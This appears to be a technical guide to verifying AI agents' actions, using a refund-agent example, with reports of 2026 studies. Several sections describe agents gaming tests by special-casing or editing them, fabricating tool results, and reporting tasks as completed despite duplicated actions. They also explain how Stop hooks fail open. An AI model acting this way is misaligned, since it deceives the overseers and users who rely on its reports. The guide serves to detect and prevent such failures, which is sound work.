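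Many users avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Prompting users too often may therefore lead them to stop reviewing actions at all.

The shop can apply its refund rules first, so that the employee sees only the cases that need judgment. Claude Code now handles most commands in a similar way, but with a classifier instead of fixed rules. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

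### What to show the reviewer

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate does not show that they spot more dangers. But a plan lets them see how the actions fit together. An employee who sees the refund and the email as one proposal can notice that the email promises money nobody has approved.

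OpenAI advises giving a reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. The example program in its approval guide shows the agent's name, the tool and its arguments. For the headphones, that would be `issue_refund` with order 4471 and 14900 cents, which isn't enough to tell whether the refund is right. A more useful request would be:

| Shown to the employee | Source |
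|---|---|
| Refund $149.00 to the original card | The exact tool call |
| Price $149.00, no earlier refund | The order database |
| Delivered 31 days ago; the limit is 30 | The order database and the refund policy |
| "I was in hospital for a month" | The customer's message |
| Confirmation email: waiting for the refund | The state of the run |

The facts in the request should come from the database and the customer's words, because a summary by the agent could repeat the mistake the employee is supposed to catch. For a related reason, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from its classifier's input, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The request should also list anything the agent has already done, since the employee may otherwise think that rejecting the refund reverses those actions too.

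One approval may also cover several actions. When an agent controls a computer through OpenAI's SDK, a single request can contain a sequence such as moving the pointer and clicking, so the application has to display the whole sequence.

Some interfaces let the reviewer change the arguments. In LangChain's email example, the reviewer can replace the address or the text before the tool sends the message. If an employee edits a refund in the same way and mistakenly types $1,490 instead of $149, a check that ran before the pause will have covered only the original amount, so the program has to check the edited call too.

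The code should repeat the check even if the employee changes nothing, because the order's record may have changed overnight. A check inside `issue_refund` does this automatically. For an exception such as the day-31 refund, the code should waive only the deadline and still enforce the price limit and the ban on second refunds.

The shop also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. LangGraph would wait indefinitely, while OpenAI advises blocking the action if the review times out. For a refund, the application could reject the request after two days and tell the customer that the shop has not yet made a decision. The rejection has to be final for that request, so that an employee who clicks "approve" on the third day can't release the refund.

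## Checking what an action did

Neither a success message nor an error from `issue_refund` settles what happened to the refund. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues distinguish four ways in which the response and the state of the world can differ:

| Type | What happens to the refund | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The provider pays the $149, but the reply gets lost | An error |
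| Delayed visibility | The refund exists, but the provider's list of refunds is a minute out of date | A timeout, then a list without the refund |
| Partial success | The provider pays the money, but the shop's order record doesn't change | Success |
| Conflict with another writer | A colleague refunds $50 after the agent's lookup, so $149 is now too much | An error |

An agent that assumes every error means the action failed, and so retries, will often perform the action twice. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 business workflows in *UndoBench* in which a server carried out a request but its reply got lost. Repeating the call duplicated an action in 53% of 960 trials. The agents ran on two small Llama models and completed 84% of the same tasks when nothing failed, so a good score on ordinary tasks is little evidence of safe recovery. Two newer commercial models duplicated actions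 in 66% and 51% of trials.

### Reading the state back

To avoid duplicates, a developer can write down what must be true after the refund and have code look it up:

1. Before the first attempt, the program saves *C(S′)*, here "exactly one refund of $149 on order 4471", and an idempotency key for this refund.
2. It sends the refund with that key.
3. It reads the provider's list of refunds through a separate, read-only connection, even if the tool has reported success.
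4. It compares the list with *C(S′)* and returns true, false or unknown.
5. On true, the agent carries on. On unknown, the program waits and reads again, and after a set time it asks a person. Only on false does it send the refund again, with the same key, and return to step 3.

The comparison might look like this:

```python
def refund_happened(order_number, amount_cents):
    try:
        refunds = provider.list_refunds(order_number)
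    except ProviderError:
        return "unknown"
    if not refunds:
        return "false" if request_has_ended() else "unknown"
    if len(refunds) == 1 and refunds[0].amount_cents == amount_cents:
        return "true"
    raise NeedsReview(refunds)
```

The last line handles refunds that exist but are wrong. If the provider has already paid twice, *C(S′)* is false, but a retry wouldn't fix that and could cause a third payment. The function therefore returns "false" only when the refund is missing and the original request can no longer take effect. A fuller version would also check the refund's status, so that a failed refund doesn't count as a payment.

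A simpler check would ask only whether a refund exists. It would miss several errors:

| Refunds on the provider's record | A refund exists | Right order, amount and count |
|---|---|---|
| $149.00 on order 4471 | Pass | Pass |
| $1.49 on order 4471 | Pass | Fail |
| $74.50 on order 4471, twice | Pass | Fail |
| $149.00 on the same customer's order 4417 | Pass, if the check searches by customer | Fail |

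*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) measured how many hazardous actions get past a check when one of its conditions is removed. The complete check let none through. Without the condition on duplicates, it let through 25% both in tests with delayed visibility and in tests with ambiguous outcomes.

### When a retry is safe

An empty list of refunds has three possible explanations. The request may have failed for good, it may still be in progress, or the refund may exist but not yet appear on the list. Without a key, a retry duplicates the refund in the last two cases. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore allow a retry only under this rule:

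*retry allowed* = *the original key still protects the request* **or** *in every world consistent with the evidence, the original attempt has ended and had no effect*

Either condition is enough in theory, but the procedure above requires both where possible. This protects the customer if the provider ignores keys or the list is wrong.

Li (2026) proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone cannot always meet the second condition. Suppose a $74.50 refund request times out because it never reached the provider. An agent that is certain to complete the task must eventually send it again, say within ten minutes. Now suppose the request did reach the provider but sits in a queue for 20 minutes. For the first ten minutes, the agent sees the same things in both cases, so it resends the request in both, and in the second case the provider pays the refund twice. Waiting longer before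 resending doesn't solve the problem, because the request could stay in the queue even longer.

If the provider guarantees that every request finishes within Δ seconds and that the list is at most λ seconds out of date, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds and then trust an empty list. Few providers document such limits.

An idempotency key makes the wait unnecessary, but only if the provider supports keys. In the *UndoBench* tests, the two commercial models recovered in 33% of the trials they could normally complete when only some servers supported keys, and in 97% after Sah and colleagues added support to every server.

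The first attempt must also carry the key, and every retry must reuse it. Li found no duplicates among 432 retries that reused the original key, but 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key produced a duplicate. Keys can expire, too. The provider in *RetryBench* keeps them for 24 hours, and after that a shop needs other proof that the first attempt had no effect before it retries.

The program should choose the key, because a model may pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid key for a request and also showed it an invalid one. Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time.

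### A small test of verify-before-retry

In August 2026, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that checks the state before it repeats a call. In one simulated task, the agent activates a customer's account and sends exactly one welcome message. In the other, it records an invoice. A single model, Gemini Flash-Lite, did each task 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times with plain retries at each of three fault levels, for a total of 300 runs. At the high level, calls had a 35% chance of a timeout after dispatch and smaller chances of the other three faults.

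| Task | Faults | Runs with duplicates: plain retry | With the wrapper | Success: plain retry | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
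| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Each cell has 25 runs, so one run counts for four percentage points. The drops in duplicates at high fault are too large to explain by chance. For the activation task, the p-values are 0.0502 at low fault and 0.0622 at medium fault, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper calls the reduction significant in every setting.

The comparison also favours the wrapper because the prompt for plain retry told the model to repeat failed calls without checking the state and to leave out idempotency keys. The results therefore measure the wrapper's advantage over deliberate blind retrying, which many models would not do by default.

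The 100% success rate on the activation task overstates performance. The stated condition for success covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages, though the task calls for exactly one. At high fault, five of the 25 successful runs contained a duplicate action, and counting those as failures would lower the success rate to 80%.

A separate experiment on the activation task compared the parts of the wrapper at the medium fault level. Success was about 58% with plain retry, 80% with checking but no retry, and 72% with both. Duplicate rates were about 42%, 20% and 28%, respectively. The success and duplicate rates add up to 100% for each method, which suggests that this experiment did count duplicates as failures. Adding retries to checking probably lowered the success rate because each new attempt could produce another fault. A shop could reasonably start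 with checking alone and send unconfirmed refunds to an employee.

The wrapper needs changes before anyone uses it for refunds. Its idempotency key combines the agent, the action, the arguments and the time interval in which the request falls. If the model requests the same refund again in the next interval, the key changes and the provider may pay twice. Two legitimate $20 refunds in the same interval could also share a key, and the provider would drop the second. A key derived from the approved refund's identifier avoids both problems.

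The published algorithm also accepts a success message without checking the state, so it would miss a partial success that the tool reports as complete. After its last retry, it returns "failure" without reading the new response. The study allowed one retry per call, so the published algorithm would report every retry as a failure, even one that worked. The program used in the experiments may differ. In a real refund tool, the code should read the state once more after the last attempt and return "unknown" if that doesn't show whether the refund went through.

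### Larger tests and late requests

Li tested a version of this wrapper in a much larger study, with nine models, six simulated services and 25,930 runs. The wrapper barely helped the strongest models. When something went wrong, GPT-6 Sol carried out every action exactly once in 79% of runs without the wrapper and 78% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 77% of runs either way. The weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved from 59% to 62%.

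The strong models gained little because they already check before retrying. When the six frontier models were told to do everything exactly once, they duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs where only the reply was lost. They duplicated an action in 56% of runs where the original request was still on its way, because they checked, found nothing and tried again. The rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice. That fault produces no error, so the agent has no reason to check.

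Keys helped far more. When every service accepted them, the duplicate rate in the relevant tests fell from 28% to 4%. Waiting was a good substitute only when delays were short. Waiting two minutes before checking gave 99% success when late requests took 90 seconds, but even an hour's wait gave only 84% when delays ran up to two hours.

Some common safeguards made results worse. Many client libraries automatically repeat a timed-out request before any error reaches the model. These retries cut the exactly-once success rate in Li's tests from 72% to 50%, so they are best switched off for any action without an idempotency key. Frontier models also duplicated actions more often when they could read an up-to-date record (28%) than when they had no way to check (13%). They trusted the record, although it could not show a request still in transit, whereas without one they usually asked a person.

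A tool's wording can have a similar effect. One version of the wrapper included a notice to the model that the wrapper would check before any repeat. With late requests, GPT-6 Sol then asked a person in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so those final reports would not have alerted anyone.

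Partial changes are harder still to recover from. Sah and colleagues interrupted four workflows at different moments. When the action had finished but the reply was lost, workflows recovered in 75% of trials if the agent checked before retrying, and in 43% if it simply retried. When the action was interrupted halfway, the rates were 26% with a check and zero without. In one workflow, the interrupted action left a lock file that blocked every further attempt. The shop has the same problem if the provider pays a refund but the order record doesn't change. A check can find the mismatch, but the agent needs a tool that corrects the record, because repeating the whole refund would not fix it.

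### Incomplete and invented results

Tools that only read data can also mislead an agent. If a customer asks how much the shop has refunded them this year and the tool returns only half of the refunds without an error, the agent will probably add up that half and report it as the total.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested tool faults in 2,100 runs with four models. When a tool returned part of the data as if it were complete, agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38% of runs. When a tool denied access, they did so in 15% of runs and usually reported the problem instead. In one case, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows.

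In one study, adding a monitor reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. A stronger model watched the agent's steps, while code checked that the values in the final answer appeared in the tool results and recalculated any totals. But if the tool returned incomplete rows, recalculating from them gives the same wrong total, so a tool should also return the number of rows that exist so that code can detect missing ones.

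Agents also sometimes report results from tools that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models with simulated tools and found this in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of the problem came from the program that handled the model's output, which looked for a final answer before it looked for a tool request. When the model wrote both in the same piece of text, the program accepted the answer and never ran the tool. The program can prevent this by stopping the model's text after a tool request, running the tool, and accepting a final answer only in a later turn.

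Frameworks that receive tool calls as separate, structured data avoid that mistake, but the model can still make a false claim in its reply. An invented result can also lead to real actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a reservation page without taking the snapshot it needed to read the page. The agent then created two calendar events with "confirmed" flight details and told the user that the booking was complete.

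Receipts can expose an agent's false claim that it called a tool. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the program that runs the tools sign a receipt for each call, using a secret key the model doesn't have. The receipt contains the tool's name and fingerprints of its arguments and result. If the shop required every claimed action to cite a receipt, code could reject "I have sent your confirmation" when no receipt for `send_email` exists. A receipt for `issue_refund` would show only that the tool ran and what it returned, so the shop would still have to check that the refund went through.

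### Holding back and undoing actions

Reading the state back is too late for an action that nobody can reverse, such as an email announcing a refund that then fails. The program can instead hold the email until the refund is confirmed. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built a system that does this for groups of related actions. A developer labels each tool by how its effects can be handled:

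- Reversible actions, such as a hotel booking, run at once, and the system cancels them if the group fails.
- Actions that can wait without anyone noticing, such as writing a local file, run only when the group succeeds.
- Irreversible actions, such as emails and money transfers, also wait. The agent receives a message that the action is queued.

In a test with 500 emails that should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, while a system that relied on undoing actions afterwards sent 400. Two older methods also sent none once configured for email. When the researchers labelled the email wrongly, however, 300 went out.

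Even if the system holds back a refund and its confirmation email together, it releases them one after another. Both are irreversible, so if the second fails, the first can't be undone. The shop should therefore issue the refund, check it, and only then send the email.

Database designers have used sagas for reversible actions since 1987. A saga pairs each step with a compensating action that reverses it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to groups of agents and saves each step's inputs, outputs and context so that the program has a record of exactly what to reverse. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues added compensation to LangGraph in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), using a log of tool calls and fixed code.

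In the hardest test of RAC, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC managed this in two of three runs and LangGraph alone in none. With the stronger GPT-5.4, both failed all three. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but they show that compensation can fail even when every step has a clear reversal.

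Two of RAC's design choices would also be risky for the shop. If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is wrong for `send_email`. Its published algorithm also retries temporary errors without first reading the state, which is safe for refunds only if they use an idempotency key.

Compensation is a new action with its own risks. To reverse a mistaken refund, the shop would usually have to charge the customer again, and that charge could time out too. If several agents are working at once, one may already have acted on a change that another is about to reverse, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out.

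A recovery program must be able to stop without claiming either success or failure. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps "unknown" and a handoff to a person as separate outcomes. In its simulations, a program that planned several steps ahead safely completed 28 of 37 cases, but so did three simpler programs. Two small language models completed 30 of 58 cases when they received the planner's advice, and 9 when they had only the evidence. These results make ordinary code a good candidate for choosing whether to wait, check or retry.

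### What the frameworks supply

None of the five frameworks in the earlier table has a ready-made check of an action's effect, and ToolGate's postconditions test only the returned result. LangGraph, CrewAI and the workflow engine Temporal can retry steps and save progress, but according to Mohammadi and colleagues, they don't delay an external action until the related work has finished.

Undoing actions is also left to the developer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes. Perera and colleagues judged that developers could add compensation using the hooks in the OpenAI Agents SDK, LlamaIndex, Semantic Kernel and AutoGen, but would have to wrap each tool in Pydantic AI and smolagents.

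Switching frameworks is unlikely to reduce duplicates. Li ran the same models in three production agent programs and in a bare loop, and the duplicate rate stayed between 26% and 30%. Sah and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between LangGraph and direct tool calls.

The tools themselves matter more. MCP lets a server mark a tool as idempotent, but this is only a hint, and nothing enforces it. Li proposes that the standard add an argument for idempotency keys, a status query for every tool that changes something, and documented limits on delays. In the meantime, a developer can put the key, the status query and the comparison inside `issue_refund`.

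## Tests and other executable checks of finished work

A developer can check a newly written program by running it and comparing its behaviour with the request. Code can confirm a refund by looking up its record, but a new program usually has no such record. The result of running the program does not depend on what the agent reports about its own work.

Suppose the shop changes its policy so that customers can have several refunds on one order, as long as the total stays within the price. A developer asks a coding agent to update the refund rule. Leaving out the other conditions, the agent writes:

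```python
def refund_allowed(order, amount_cents):
    return 0 < amount_cents <= order.price_cents
```

The agent runs the existing tests, which all pass, and reports that the task is done. But the function ignores earlier refunds, so a customer could receive $149 twice for the same headphones. Most routine checks would miss this:

| Check | What it does | Result for this function |
|---|---|---|
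| Compiler or type checker | Looks for code that can't run or values of the wrong type | Pass |
| Linter | Searches the code for known bad patterns, such as unused variables | Pass |
| Existing unit tests | Call the function with fixed inputs and compare the answers | Pass, because no test order has an earlier refund |
| Screenshot | Compares a page with its design | Pass, because the refund page looks right |
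| Data reconciliation | Compares records that should agree, such as orders and refunds | Fail, but only once a customer has received too much |

Reconciliation should compare individual records as well as totals. If the shop's books omit one $149 refund and list another $149 refund twice, the total is still correct.

### A failing test and a repair

To catch the fault before any money moves, the developer writes a test from the new policy:

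```python
def test_refunds_stay_within_price():
    order = Order(price_cents=14900, refunded_cents=10000)
    assert refund_allowed(order, 4900)
    assert not refund_allowed(order, 5000)
```

The shop has already refunded $100 of the $149, so $49 remains. The first assertion passes. The second fails, because the function compares $50 with the full price and allows it. The test program prints the failed line and ends with a non-zero exit code, the usual way for a command to signal failure. The agent reads this output and changes the last line of the function:

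```python
    return 0 < amount_cents <= order.price_cents - order.refunded_cents
```

Both assertions now pass. The test needs both, because a function that refused every refund would satisfy the second one alone.

### Anthropic's advice on feedback

Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*, from September 2025, describes an agent's work as a loop of gathering context, acting, verifying and repeating. It lists three kinds of feedback for the verifying step:

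- **Rules.** Anthropic considers clearly defined rules the best feedback, especially if the agent learns which rule failed and why. A linter is one example. For an agent that writes emails, an invalid address could produce an error, and an address the user has never written to could produce a warning.
- **Visual feedback.** The agent takes a screenshot of a page it has built and compares it with what the user requested. One screenshot covers only one window size, so the agent may need several.
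- **A model judge.** Another model assesses qualities such as tone. Anthropic calls this "generally not a very robust method".

A more practical guide from Anthropic explains how to set up the loop for code. The developer makes all the checks run with one command, such as `make test`, and gives the agent a measurable target. For a bug fix, the agent first writes a test that reproduces the bug and confirms that it fails for the expected reason. The developer has this test committed before the agent starts on the fix, and a hook then blocks edits to test files. For visual work, the agent compares screenshots with a design and adjusts the page, usually for two or three rounds.

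According to the guide, passing a test that existed before the fix and that the agent couldn't rewrite proves the bug is gone. This claim is too strong because the test covers only the inputs the developer chose.

### Refusing to let the agent stop

An instruction to run the tests before finishing is easy for a model to skip. In the Claude Agent SDK, a developer can enforce it with a Stop hook, which runs when the agent has finished responding. Here `run` stands for the developer's own code for starting a command:

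```python
async def require_tests(input_data, tool_use_id, context):
    result = await run("make test")
    if result.exit_code == 0:
        return {}
    return {"decision": "block", "reason": result.output}
```

If the tests pass, the empty result lets the agent stop. If they fail, `block` keeps the agent working, and the model receives the test output as the reason. A shell script can do the same by exiting with code 2. The test command may signal failure with a different code, so the script has to convert it to 2. Anthropic does this in an example that runs `npm test` before an agent may mark a task as completed.

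There are several ways for the agent to stop without passing the tests:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| The hook crashes | The agent stops, even if the developer has set `onFailure` to `"block"` |
| The hook exceeds its time limit (600 seconds by default) | The agent stops unless another hook blocks it |
| Stop hooks block eight times in a row with no tool call in between | Claude Code ends the turn |
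| The run reaches its maximum number of turns | The hook may not run |
| The user interrupts, or the model's API returns an error | The Stop hook doesn't run |

A Stop hook therefore fails open. A 12-minute test suite would exceed the default time limit every time, and the agent would stop as if the tests had passed. The developer can raise the limit, but Anthropic provides no setting that makes a crashed Stop hook prevent the agent from stopping.

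The limit of eight also protects less against endless work than it seems to, because the count resets whenever the agent calls a tool. An agent that edits a file between attempts can continue until it reaches its turn or spending limit. The `stop_hook_active` field indicates that the agent is already continuing because of an earlier block. A developer can use it to let a stuck agent stop, but a hook that always does so gives the agent only one chance to fix its work.

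A Stop hook also runs when the agent ends its reply with a question. If the agent asks whether pending refunds count towards the total, `require_tests` will send it back to work without an answer. The hook should let the agent stop in such cases and mark the task as unfinished.

### A loop around the agent

The developer can also run the tests from the program that started the agent:

```python
async def finish(message):
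    for attempt in range(5):
        await run_agent(message)
        result = await run("make test")
        if result.exit_code == 0:
            return "accepted"
        message = "The tests failed:\n" + result.output
    return "needs a person"
```

`run_agent` continues the same conversation each time. This loop works with any framework, and it runs the tests even if the agent reached its turn limit. If `run` raises an error, the function never returns "accepted", so the check fails closed. But the developer has to write more code, including time limits and handling for agent errors.

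A Stop hook needs less code than an outer program and gives the agent feedback within the same run. The two work well together, with the hook helping the agent repair its work and the outer program accepting or rejecting the result.

### How often passing work is wrong

Much of the evidence on using tests to check agents' finished work comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and succeeds if the patch passes tests from the project's own fix.

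In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of these tasks. They had a model write subtly wrong patches that still passed, then generated tests to reject them. Of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, 2,184 (about one in five) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Models also helped decide which behaviour was correct, so some rejections may be mistaken.

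One of their examples is from Django, a web framework that had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that didn't convert the password to text passed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar gap in another Django task, where the tests checked the function named in the issue but not a second function that depended on it.

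Maintainers reject even more of the patches that pass the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 agent patches, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers weren't told who wrote which, and they accepted only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' passing patches.

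Some of these rejections were for poor style, so the study does not show that half of the patches were faulty. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would have had. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

Tests can also fail correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a particular implementation. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the faulty tasks found in the audit,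 about 82, already make up 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

A test that rejects correct work is especially harmful when an agent must pass it to finish, because the agent can't finish honestly but may still be able to cheat.

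### Passing a test without doing the task

In the refund task, an agent could add a line that refuses refunds of exactly $50. The developer's test would pass, but a $60 refund would still go through.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents pass tests by violating the written requirement. They changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the requirement and told the agents to follow the requirement, so agents could pass only by violating it. When they changed one expected value in SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of them. On short, self-contained programming problems with the same kind of change, it passed 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested case differently.

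Allowing several submissions, with repeated feedback, raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised it from 33% to 38% on tasks with contradictory tests. A completion gate may have the same side effect.

When agents could flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A Stop hook could offer the same option by accepting either passing tests or a report that the tests conflict with the requirement.

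Newer models still do this, at very different rates. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three Claude models the short programming problems from ImpossibleBench in November 2026:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

In every case, the agent had written code to fit the one altered test. In 16 of 55 such runs, including some from a follow-up condition, it did so before running any test, so repeated failures can't fully explain the behavior.

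When Ghosh added a sentence to the instructions telling Sonnet not to write special cases for tests, its violations on 60 of the tasks fell from 22 to 1, and it solved as many of the original tasks as before. Asking for a final report also helped. All 55 reports disclosed the special case, whereas Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 runs before being asked.

In larger projects, code can more easily pass the tests without working as a whole. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase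 in code size.

The paper calls this whole gap reward hacking, which overstates the case, because an agent can also fail to make two features work together without cheating. Some agents clearly did cheat, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" with stored answers to the visible tests. The researchers also tried three kinds of outer loop, including one that kept the best version so far and one that explored several versions in parallel. More attempts did not reliably close the gap with any of the three.

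### Tests the agent cannot edit or see

Blocking an agent's edits to test files stops the simplest form of cheating, but a hook on the editing tools misses changes made through the shell. Restoring the original tests before the final run is safer. Ghosh's setup goes further by shutting down the agent's container, copying the finished files out and testing the copy where the agent can't reach it. None of these measures stops an agent from writing code that fits the tests it has read.

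Hidden tests address that problem. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, hiding the tests cut violations to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, probably because they had less to check their work against. A developer can still give the agent feedback by showing it some tests and hiding others. For the refund rule, a hidden test with a $60 refund would expose the line that refuses only $50. Once the agent sees the details of a failed hidden test, that test is no longer hidden, so the developer needs to send the work to a person or use new tests for the next attempt.

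Hidden tests can still be weak. Agents don't see the tests in SWE-bench Verified, yet a fifth of the patches that passed them failed stronger tests. An agent may also find the answer elsewhere, such as in a public copy of the project. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate on a benchmark fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under stricter test conditions. The company says its own model's score on another benchmark reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes.

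### Tests written from the requirement

If the agent had written tests by reading its first version of `refund_allowed`, it might have included one that expects a second $149 refund to succeed, and that test would have passed until someone fixed the bug.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured this with 11 models and 318 Java methods that contained real bugs. They ran each generated test on the buggy method and on its repaired version:

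| What the model saw | Tests that confirmed the bug | Tests that found the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The buggy code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Only the description | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| The repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

A model wrote the descriptions from the buggy code and was told to state what each method was meant to do. The descriptions helped only when the models looking for bugs could not see the code. With the description alone, the models found bugs in 73 of the 318 methods on average, compared with 45 when they saw only the code. They still missed most bugs, partly because a description derived from faulty code can repeat the fault.

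*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) found that tests based on rules a model had derived caught 47% as many bugs as tests based on rules written by a person. The derived rules mostly missed errors and boundary cases that the original request had left out. Asking the model for such cases helped it list them, but it still got some of the expected results wrong. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise concludes that people need to check the expected results, even when a model has a written description to work from.

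For the refund rule, someone who knows the policy should decide the boundary cases. A refund of exactly the remaining $49 should pass, but the policy has no rule on whether a pending refund counts towards the total.

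## Models that judge an agent's work

Rules and state checks can pass a $149 refund to a customer who asked for only $20 back, because catching the mistake requires comparing the refund with the customer's message. A model judge, a language model asked to decide whether an action or output is correct, can make that comparison.

### What a judge receives and returns

The program that calls the judge can give it four kinds of information:

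| Part of the prompt | For the $20 refund |
|---|---|
| Task | The customer's message and the refund policy |
| Record of the run | Each tool call, its result and the agent's reply |
| Final state | The provider's list of refunds, read after the run |
| Criteria | "The refund matches the request"; "the reply is true" |

A model's verdict can be worthless if it is given only part of the run to judge. On the simulated support desk, Mohammadi gave a mid-sized model only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the model flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because it received exactly the same text for them. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

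The judge may return a pass or fail, a probability, a score or a written explanation. A program can use the verdict to block the next step, as JevAct does with its small decision model. It can also send the explanation back to the agent. The travel planner in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) does both. A model reads the agent's notes and checks that they contain a suitable flight and its price. The agent gets feedback and can't move on to the next booking until the notes pass this check.

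A framework can also use the verdict to choose the best of several attempts. This works for code, because each attempt can run in its own copy of the project. It doesn't work for actions like issuing a refund, because every attempt would pay the customer again.

### The same context or a fresh one

The simplest way to judge an agent's work is to ask the agent to check it in the same conversation. In an early study from 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models corrected their own reasoning unreliably without outside feedback and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones, as *AhaPro* (2026) recounts. Stechly and colleagues reported similar limits on reasoning and planning tasks in 2024. Outside feedback can be just a failed test or the location of the faulty step. Models correct more errors when they are given the location, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the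 error.

Developers have since trained models to correct themselves, but the problem has not disappeared. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, including reasoning models, accuracy eventually fell as self-correction got longer. Tsui (2026) tested 14 open models without reasoning training. These models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors in text from someone else.

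That result suggests moving the review to a new conversation. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors:

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, once | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same conversation, twice | 22.7% | 21.0% |
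| New conversation, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| New conversation, with the work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |

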